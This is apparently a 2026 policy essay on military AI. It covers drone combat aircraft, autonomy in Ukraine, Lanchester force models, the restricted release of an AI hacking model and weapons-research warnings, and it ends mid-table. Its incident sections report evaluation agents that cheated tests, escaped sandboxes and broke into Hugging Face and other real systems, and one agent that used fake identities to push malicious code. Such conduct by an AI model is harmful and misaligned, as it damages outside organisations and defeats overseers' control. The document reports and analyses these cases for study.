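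Some airpower specialists doubt that these aircraft are a good use of money. The Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026), to which the London defence think tank RUSI contributed, reports the criticism that most ways of adding such drones produce a less effective force than using the same money and people for more weapons and decoys for piloted jets. This is the right comparison, because a CCA has to be more useful than whatever else the same budget would buy, not just better than nothing.

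### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has far more combat experience with drones than any air force has with CCAs, but the term "autonomous drone" covers several very different machines there. With remote control, a person watches the drone's camera and steers until impact. With autonomous final approach, a person picks the target on the screen and software steers the last stretch. With autonomous choice of target, software searches an area, selects targets it classifies as enemy and attacks them without human approval.

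*Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) reports on a visit to Ukraine, where humans still piloted most drones on both sides by radio. These drones were useless without the radio link, so both armies invested in jamming. Both have since flown drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, but the fibre adds some weight and limits how freely the drone can move.

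Jamming is the main reason to automate the final approach. The radio link tends to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are close. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Software to keep a vehicle centred in a camera image for that long is much easier to build than software to tell a tank from a tractor or a soldier from a farmer.

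Russian industry is building parts of a system that could choose its own targets. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a study from the US Army War College's press, describes a ZALA reconnaissance drone that automatically detects, identifies and tracks targets. It works with the Lancet, an attack drone whose export version flies up to 45 kilometres. A drone that can find and follow a target automatically would have most of what it needs to choose one. Whether a person still approves each attack depends on how the army uses the equipment, which can't be determined from a product description.

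The public figures do not separate these cases. The Fox News opinion article *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought* states that drones caused 96% of Russian battlefield casualties in one month of early 2026. Even if that figure is right, it includes remotely piloted drones, so it provides hardly any evidence about autonomy. It is also in tension with a RAND assessment, which found that mass in Ukraine had come primarily from artillery and treated drones as a cheap complement. The two may describe different stages of the war. There seems to be no reliable count of strikes in which software steered the final approach, or of those in which it chose the target.

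Ground robots are further behind. Both armies use them mainly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, usually under remote control. Drones face few obstacles in open air, but ground vehicles run into mud, ditches, rubble and wire within their first few hundred metres, and hills and buildings block their radio links. Even robots with little intelligence can be valuable, because they can make supply runs that would otherwise put a driver's life at risk.

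### Why physical action lags behind simulation

A simulated aircraft can crash a million times without damaging anything, and a computer can run the flights faster than real time. Real tests use fuel, crews and airspace, and the X-62A's teams took about nine months to complete 21 flights. But a simulator never matches the real aircraft exactly, so the Air Force Research Laboratory considers it critical to test simulator-trained agents in flight.

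AlphaDogfight's winner did not have to cope with sensor errors, which make the real task much harder. An infrared sensor directly measures a target's direction but not its distance. An aircraft can estimate the distance by moving sideways and measuring how far the direction shifts, much as two eyes judge depth. The error in the estimate is roughly R²θ / b, where R is the distance, b is the sideways movement and θ is the error in the measured angle. If the aircraft moves 5 kilometres sideways and the angle is off by a thousandth of a radian (about 0.06 degrees), the estimate is off by about half a kilometre for a target 50 kilometres away and two kilometres for one 100 kilometres away. The target also moves while the aircraft takes these measurements, which makes its distance harder to estimate.

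Cloud can hide a target from an infrared camera, and ice or gusts change how the aircraft flies. Random noise averages out over many measurements, but an enemy uses a jammer or decoy to push the estimate in whichever direction does the most harm.

More data from real combat should help with some of this. The Fox News article describes a Ukrainian nonprofit that has collected more than 2 million hours of drone footage since 2022, which developers used to retrain targeting models. But footage helps most with recognising things that have already appeared on camera, and it cannot prepare a drone for a camouflage net that the enemy introduces next month.

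People still have to fuel the aircraft, load its missiles, replace worn parts and get the supplies to a base within range while the enemy attacks it. Air Force testers are now studying how ground crews will handle Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). Better piloting software does not change most of this work, so planners who see a rival's AI improve in simulation should expect its air force to improve more slowly.

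### When numbers beat quality

Burdette and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might change warfare more generally in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which RAND published in January. They divide war into contests of quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In the cyber contest, they expect AI eventually to favour defenders. They conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that draw on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

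Their argument about quantity starts with the savings from leaving out the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and a force could store it for years like a missile because it doesn't need to practise flying. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which summarises the study, gives an estimate that a robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20.

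To judge whether cheaper aircraft can make up for being worse, the study uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let A be the number of crewed aircraft and D the number of drones. Each aircraft destroys drones at a rate a, and each drone destroys aircraft at a rate d. Losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −dD and dD/dt = −aA

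(On the left, d marks a rate of change, and on the right it is the drones' kill rate.) Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − dD² stays constant throughout the battle. This result, known as Lanchester's square law, means that each side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, and that the side with the greater strength wins if both fight to the end.

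Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. Suppose an aircraft is nine times as effective as a drone. Then 100 aircraft, with a strength of 9 × 100² = 90,000, are evenly matched with 300 drones, with a strength of 300² = 90,000. A ninefold advantage in quality offsets only a threefold disadvantage in numbers. At equal spending, the drones win if each costs less than a third as much as an aircraft. In general, a drone's break-even price is 1/√e of an aircraft's price, where e is the number of times more effective the aircraft is.

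RAND's example pits 300 superior jets against 950 drones, with the same ninefold gap in effectiveness. The jets' strength is 810,000 and the drones' is 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left (the square root of the difference). If a jet does cost 4.7 times as much as a drone, it would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective for the jets to match the drones at equal spending.

In 1944 the Allies built over 167,000 aircraft and the Axis powers about 68,000, according to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs. The study treats the ninefold advantage of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51 Mustang as roughly the most that quality can offer against a capable enemy. But the Me 262 is a weak basis for that limit, because American pilots often caught the jets while they were taking off or landing, and the equations don't describe that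 kind of fighting.

The advantage is also easy to mismeasure, because kills per loss depend on the relative size of the forces as well as their effectiveness. "Nine times as effective" means that an aircraft kills at nine times a drone's rate, which produces nine kills per loss only when the two forces are equal in number. When 100 aircraft face 300 drones, the law predicts three kills per loss at the start. If an air force achieved nine kills per loss while outnumbered three to one, its aircraft would be 27 times as effective as the drones, and a planner who put nine into the formula would underrate them by a factor of three.

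### Testing the square law

The law assumes that every aircraft and drone is in range of the enemy, that each shooter aims at a particular target and moves on when it is destroyed, and that nobody runs out of fuel, missiles or spare parts. None of this is quite true of air combat. In the table, both sides have the same budget, enough for 100 jets or 470 drones at RAND's price ratio, and the ninefold advantage still applies. The figures are illustrative because the price ratio and the advantage come from different aircraft.

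| How the battle goes | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 drones fight at once | Drones | 362 |
| 30% of the drones cannot fly | Drones | 135 |
| The drones arrive in two equal waves | Drones | 143 |
| The drones arrive in three equal waves | Jets | 43 |
| Numbers count once instead of twice | Jets | 48 |

Drones are in serious danger if they arrive in waves instead of all at once. Cheap aircraft tend to have shorter range, so an air force may have to scatter them among bases near the front, and getting hundreds of them to one place at the same moment is difficult. Jamming could also break up the formation. Maintenance has a large effect because the force's strength depends on the square of the number of drones that can fly. If 30% of them can't fly, the force loses about half its strength.

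The last row uses Lanchester's linear law, in which strength is effectiveness times numbers. It applies when a battle breaks into separate duels, so that extra drones cannot all fight at once, or when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Under this law, 100 jets with a ninefold advantage match 900 drones, so a drone must cost less than a ninth of a jet to win at equal spending. If a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, the drones win at equal spending under the square law but lose under the linear law. The case for mass seems to depend mainly on which law applies, and better AI could affect that, since software that coordinates many drones would move a battle towards the square law.

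Weapons narrow the price gap too, because a missile costs the same whichever aircraft carries it. If a full load for each aircraft costs 85% as much as a drone, an armed jet costs only (4.7 + 0.85) / (1 + 0.85), or 3 times, as much as an armed drone, and the advantage at equal spending disappears. A limited supply of missiles can also favour the drones. A jet with six missiles that each hit half the time destroys three drones on average and then has to leave, however good its pilot is.

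Missile combat may also be too sudden for Lanchester's equations, in which losses build up gradually. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, another Army War College publication, considers them alongside the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer. In Hughes's model, a force fires a volley, the defenders stop what they can, and the rest does the damage:

losses = (shots fired on target − shots stopped) / hits needed to destroy one defender

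Suppose 300 drones each fire one accurate missile at 100 jets, and one hit destroys a jet. If each jet can defeat two missiles with decoys, jamming and manoeuvre, 100 missiles get through and could destroy the entire force. If each jet can defeat three, none gets through. A modest improvement in defence could therefore save the whole force. This is a reason to take seriously the RUSI criticism, which proposes spending the money on weapons and decoys for piloted jets.

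On balance, the square law supports buying some cheap drones but gives little reason to replace most crewed fighters with them. It also favours whichever country can build more. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND paper (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that large numbers of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. That is possible, but a rival with larger forces and more factories can buy drones too, and China already makes most of the world's small commercial ones.

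### Hiding, finding and command

Burdette and colleagues think AI could make military forces easier to hide, even as sensors and the AI that combines their data improve. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would hide real forces among false ones by directing decoys, sending false radio traffic and timing movements for the gaps between satellite passes. If one missile launcher stands among 99 decoys, software that correctly rejects 90% of the decoys still leaves about ten, so the attacker has to strike about 11 objects to be sure of hitting the launcher.

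They support this with the computer science result that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers routinely find good answers to many NP-hard problems, whose typical cases are much easier than the worst ones. A hider would have to keep producing hard cases, and the finder might respond with a new type of sensor that the decoys do not fool. The stronger point is that no amount of intelligence can recover information that the sensors never collected. One of the seven researchers, Edward Geist, had already argued in 2019 that misdirection was winning, in Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception*, so the two works are not independent support for the claim.

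The argument is mildly reassuring for missile submarines, because a navy that fears better detection could add decoys that sound like submarines instead of relying on silence alone. But the decoys would have to improve as fast as the sensors throughout a submarine's 42-year service life.

The study predicts that AI will leave in place the existing compromise of mission command, in which senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. More computing power at headquarters would not let an AI direct everything from there, because a unit at the front sees things that headquarters does not, and jamming can cut the link between them. The F-22 pilot giving broad directives to a Fury drone is a small example of the same arrangement. It may suit the American military better than the Chinese one, whose senior officers are used to close control and would have to trust a drone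 to act when they cannot reach it.

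## AI that finds and exploits software flaws: Claude Mythos

A copy of a program in a laboratory behaves almost exactly like the copy in a bank or a warship, and an AI system can attack the laboratory copy as often as its operators can afford. Aircraft simulators never quite match real aircraft, which is one reason AI pilots have improved more slowly in the air than on a screen. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at attacking software that it would not release the model to the public.

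### Why coding skill carries over to hacking

A software flaw is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 50 letters but never checks the length. A user who types 500 letters will overwrite whatever the computer stores next to the name. An exploit uses such a flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as crash the machine or run their own commands on it. A serious attack often needs several flaws, because the first may give the attacker only an ordinary user's access.

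Programmers and attackers both have to work out what code will do, which may differ from what its writer intended. An input that breaks a program can help a programmer fix the flaw or an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, every developer that trains a better coding model also gets a better hacking model, whether or not it wants one, and an intelligence service watching a rival has no separate weapons project to look for.

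An agent searching for flaws reads the code, guesses where it might fail, writes an input to test the guess and runs the program. If the program crashes, the agent uses the crash details to improve the input. Otherwise it tries somewhere else. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly and with little computing power. This also helps in training, since a successful break-in gives a clear reward. A live network is harder to practise on, because attackers rarely have a copy of it and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

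### Project Glasswing

Anthropic said on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three programs have fixed these flaws.

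Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. Anthropic wanted defenders to search their own code for flaws before other developers built equally capable models.

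Anthropic sells AI models and benefits when people think they are powerful. In April, outsiders could not check most of the thousands of flaws, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it will release later, for many of the flaws. Anyone can then confirm that a document existed in April, but the hash does not show how serious the flaw is.

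### How large the jump was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as different abilities. The evidence for Mythos's ability to exploit flaws is much better. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

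The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The result could also mean that curl has few flaws left, which would make it a poor test of the ability to find them. Running old and new models on the same code with the same budget would show how large the gain is.

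Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. A model that can write an exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which saves maintainers time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put Mythos Preview through simulated attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower,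 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with scores this close, but they show that models can complete the simulated attack.

These networks were easy targets because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At Mythos Preview's list prices of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, a full attempt would cost $2,500 to $12,500. A human expert charging $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for 20 hours, so the model was not obviously cheaper. Its advantage is that an attacker can start a hundred attempts at once. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time, although a defended network might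 shut the attacker out after the first.

### From restricted access to general release

The defenders' head start was short. On 30 April Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models, pointed out that GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos, was already available to anyone. According to Epoch AI, such comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version given to Glasswing partners was clearly stronger. Even so, a company that withholds its own model cannot stop a competitor from releasing one nearly as good.

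On 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes one underlying model sold in two forms. In Fable 5, the public form, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Approved defenders get Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the price of a simulated attack like AISI's had fallen by 60% in two months.

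Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Ten full-time staff at an intelligence service would work 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. Anthropic concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

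The US government intervened three days after the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that export controls imposed on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model. The government's order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders using Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Foreign ministries and banks that depended on an American model for defence learned that the US government could cut off their access overnight.

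### Whether attackers or defenders gain

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that frontier AI could increase attackers' existing advantage of needing to succeed only once, partly because the best models are becoming more expensive to run. A defender who wants to check a million lines of code has to pay to run a model on all of them, while an attacker can stop at the first useful flaw.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how much both sides invest. According to the summary of their work in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), extra investment tends to help attackers when the total is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently, each finding any given flaw with probability p. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and the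 defenders miss, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. As both sides get better at searching, this number rises and then falls. It is 9 when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, 9 again when p is 90%, and about 1 when p is 99%.

Burdette and colleagues forecast that AI will favour defenders in the long run because they expect it to help programmers write code with fewer flaws per line. This is plausible, since a developer can run the same search as an attacker before releasing the program. But AI also makes code easier to write. If flaws per line fell by 90% while companies wrote ten times as much code, the total number of flaws would stay the same. Old code is also a problem because it stays in use for decades. OpenBSD, for example, contained a 27-year-old flaw.

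Danzig, the former Navy secretary, warned in July 2025 that during the transition an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while a government may need years to replace the software the model can break. A state that expects to be safe in ten years could still suffer a crippling attack in the second year.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, and it reaches no overall verdict. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considered how AI would change each, and ended with 44 expected effects that point in different directions. CSET's version for policymakers, *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (May 2025), adds that defenders can take several actions to improve their odds. Lohn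 wrote before Mythos Preview, but the model's record so far fits this mixed picture. It has helped defenders find flaws and would help attackers exploit them, so a great deal depends on how fast organisations install fixes.

### Finding the flaw first and still losing

A software company may find a flaw before any attacker does and release a patch, a corrected version of the program. Attackers can then infer that the old version has a flaw, compare the two versions to locate it, and try to exploit it before users install the patch.

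Let h be the number of days in which half of the remaining machines install the patch, and E the number of days attackers need to build a working exploit. The share of machines still unpatched when the attacks begin is 2^(−E/h). Adding up the unpatched share over all later days gives the average exposure per machine, (h / ln 2) × 2^(−E/h) days. The table applies this formula to 10,000 machines, with invented figures for h and E.

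| Half the remaining machines patch every | Attackers need | Machines open when attacks begin | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 6,300 | 27 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 9,770 | 42 days |
| 5 days | 20 days | 625 | 0.5 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | 8,710 | 6.3 days |

The defenders found the flaw first in every row. When they patch slowly, they are still exposed to attack, and AI that cuts the time to write an exploit from 20 days to one lengthens that exposure by more than half. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten it, but installing patches six times as fast cuts it from 42 days to about 6, even when attackers need only a day to write an exploit.

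An older computer model supports the same conclusion. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* estimates that if attackers and defenders could both write their code instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without that technology. In the model, defenders' gains came from getting people to install patches sooner.

Armed forces are badly placed to patch quickly, because a warship or an air-defence radar may have to wait months until its crew can safely change the software. If half of the still-unpatched machines get a patch in each 180-day period and attackers need one day to exploit the flaw, the average machine is exposed for more than eight months. A ministry that joined a program like Glasswing without changing its maintenance schedule could end up with a long list of known but unfixed flaws.

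### Agents that got into other organisations' systems

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026, when the company was measuring how well several models could write exploits with their usual safeguards reduced. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. One agent then found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Over the next few days, agents broke into dozens of the platform's servers.

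The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

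OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what that meant. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

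Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified the source on 20 July and announced it the next day. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which also reports that the agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* presents it as somewhat reassuring that Hugging Face detected the intruders "almost instantly" with the help of AI. Even so, the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

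Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told the models they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. The models did not have to break out of a restricted environment, so these were not escapes. They used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

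The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after concluding from weak evidence that the internet it saw was simulated. A newer research model stopped when it found that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour but admits that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish one.

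AISI also had an incident, after it deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took unapproved action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

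These numbers do not give a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's is about one in 12, or nine in 43 for Mythos 5 alone. AISI's agents faced a hard task with an open connection, whereas in many of Anthropic's runs the agent must have been able to reach its intended target and had little reason to look elsewhere.

### Actors or faults in testing

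The companies could have prevented most of this with better tests. They set tasks that agents could not solve honestly, turned off safeguards, and failed to monitor the results as they came in. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could cut its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as intended).

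That explanation is incomplete, and Anthropic has since moved away from it. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models: they tended to explain away evidence that a target was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Some of AISI's agents attacked outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five frontier models AISI tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs. Better tests would give models fewer opportunities to behave this way but would not remove the tendency.

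The agents had no aim beyond the test they were taking, ran on their developers' computers, and stopped when staff shut the runs down. For now they resemble hazardous equipment more than independent powers, and whoever runs them should be held responsible. That would change if an agent copied itself to machines its developer did not control, but Anthropic reports that none of its models did so. This leaves open whether anyone could deter an agent that nobody runs.

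Planners still have to count these accidents, because a victim sees only the intrusion. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, nobody traced it to a test run by an American company. During a military crisis, a government might have to decide on a response within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic at least told their victims. Armed forces that build hacking agents will also have to test them, and have much stronger reasons to keep an accident secret.

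## AI that does weapons-relevant research: the Los Alamos warning

A hacking agent can test an exploit by running it, so it can keep trying after thousands of failures. Some scientists expect agents to search for new weapons, codebreaking methods and sensors in the same way. One detailed warning about this comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads for the US government. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the American program of record "cannot by itself preserve national security" against threats that rivals develop with AI.

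### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues describe planning for weapons with long service lives, such as the Columbia submarines and Sentinel missiles, as keeping two clocks synchronised. One measures how fast the country develops its defences, and the other measures how fast science gives rivals new options. They argue that AI should speed up the second clock far more than the first, because even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A rival could then find ways around American weapons faster than the United States could modify them. The government would therefore have to strengthen its existing weapons and also build entirely new kinds of defence.

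Some scientific breakthroughs have already come as a surprise, and Pruet and colleagues list quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI among them. This doesn't refute the argument, which only requires surprises to become more frequent. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence.

The premises don't show that the program of record will fall short. If nobody can predict the pace of science, then nobody knows whether the program will be enough. Generous and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret, which is true, but it means that the lack of public reports is weak evidence either way.

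### Three comparisons with the old pace

Generous and colleagues argue that AI has already changed the pace of science. They support this by asking what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have forecast in three fields.

The first is predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict structures that experimenters have not yet published, and judges score the match from 0 to 100. According to Generous and colleagues, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, or 0.82 points a year. They calculate that matching DeepMind's AlphaFold at that rate would have taken until the 2070s. CASP puts the 2020 results at about 85 for difficult proteins. The old rate would have reached that score in about 2081, so their estimate is roughly right and slightly cautious.

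The baseline is weak because scores of 14 and 32 are close to chance. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2023), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, explain that a random model scores about 20 to 30, a correctly folded one about 50, and one as accurate as an experiment about 90. A straight line through two near-chance scores is a poor guide to when a method will start to work. Progress then sped up before AlphaFold's success in 2020. For proteins with no close relative among known structures, the average score of the best models rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. An analyst who extended that two-year trend would have expected a score of 85 in about 2021. The 2018 gain came mainly from deep learning, which supports the claim that AI changed the pace, but it also suggests that an attentive analyst could have had two years' warning.

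For weather, Generous and colleagues use FourCastNet, a neural network that learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues estimated in *FourCastNet* (2022) that the network was about 45,000 times faster than a leading physics-based model. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a 45,000-fold gain takes 15.5 doublings, or about 23 years, which gives the Los Alamos date of 2045.

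That arithmetic is correct, but it compares models that did different jobs. The 45,000 figure is for a finer-grained version of FourCastNet that Pathak and colleagues never trained. The version they did train was even faster, but it forecast only 20 variables, compared with more than 150 for the physics model, and was generally less accurate. It also underestimated the most extreme rainfall by about 35%, compared with 15% for the physics model. AI forecasts have improved since 2022, but scarce data is a more lasting problem for weapons research. FourCastNet learned from hourly records going back to 1979, whereas the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and stopped in 1992. A designer studying conditions that no test reached would be using a network where its predictions are least reliable.

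### Predicted crystals and real ones

The comparison for materials, which matter for armour, stealth coatings and hypersonic missiles, rests on a Google DeepMind project called GNoME. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Software swaps elements in known crystals to produce candidates, and a neural network predicts each candidate's energy. A slower physics calculation checks the promising ones, and the network then trains on the results. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy. After six rounds, more than 80% of the network's choices passed the check, up from less than 6%, and the project had found 381,000 new stable crystals.

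Generous and colleagues put the traditional rate at about 2,500 a year, which makes this 152 years of work. But Merchant and colleagues report that other groups' lists grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, or about 6,500 a year, which makes it 59 years. Google claimed "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" in publicity quoted by the news site 404 Media.

Nearly all of these crystals existed only as calculations. Merchant and colleagues matched 736 of them to crystals that other researchers had made independently. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the total, contain radioactive elements of little practical use.

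Many of the predictions are doubtful because the physics calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and gives every atom its own place. In a hot furnace, similar elements swap places at random, and the product is often a disordered mixture that chemists already know. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) cites work suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to this disorder. There is also some evidence that the predicted materials are new. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 published GNoME formulas with 81,531 recorded since 1980 in the main database of known crystals, and finds no matches. However, Google selected those 5,000 by a rule it has not fully described, and a crystal with a new formula can still be a variant of a known structure.

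Trying to make the crystals is more informative. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) attempted to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, using an electric arc to melt the elements together. Three were new and formed as predicted, while ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones. Some of the failed compounds might form by another method. An earlier group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, but it worked only within a well-understood chemical family.

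The Florida test did not use candidates from GNoME, whose success rate is unknown. If that rate were also 3 in 34, about 34,000 of GNoME's 381,000 crystals would be new and possible to make, more than the 20,000 stable ones that experimenters have catalogued over decades. So GNoME could still speed up discovery even if most of its predictions failed. But chemists would have to try making all 381,000 to learn which ones are real, and would then have to find one that improves a missile.

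### The price of an idea

Generous and colleagues also make an economic argument that does not depend on these comparisons. Research organisations have long assumed that trying ten thousand solutions to a hard scientific problem costs too much. Suppose six mathematicians are looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. At $20,000 a month each, they cost $1.44 million a year and might produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, an approach Generous and colleagues call "scientific strip-mining".

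Let H be the team's cost per idea, g the machine's cost per idea, and c the cost of checking an idea from either source. The machine produces more successes per dollar than the team if its odds per idea, divided by the team's odds, are greater than

(g + c) / (H + c)

The table takes g as $0.30, which is $300 for a thousand ideas.

| Cost of checking one idea | Odds the machine needs, as a share of the team's |
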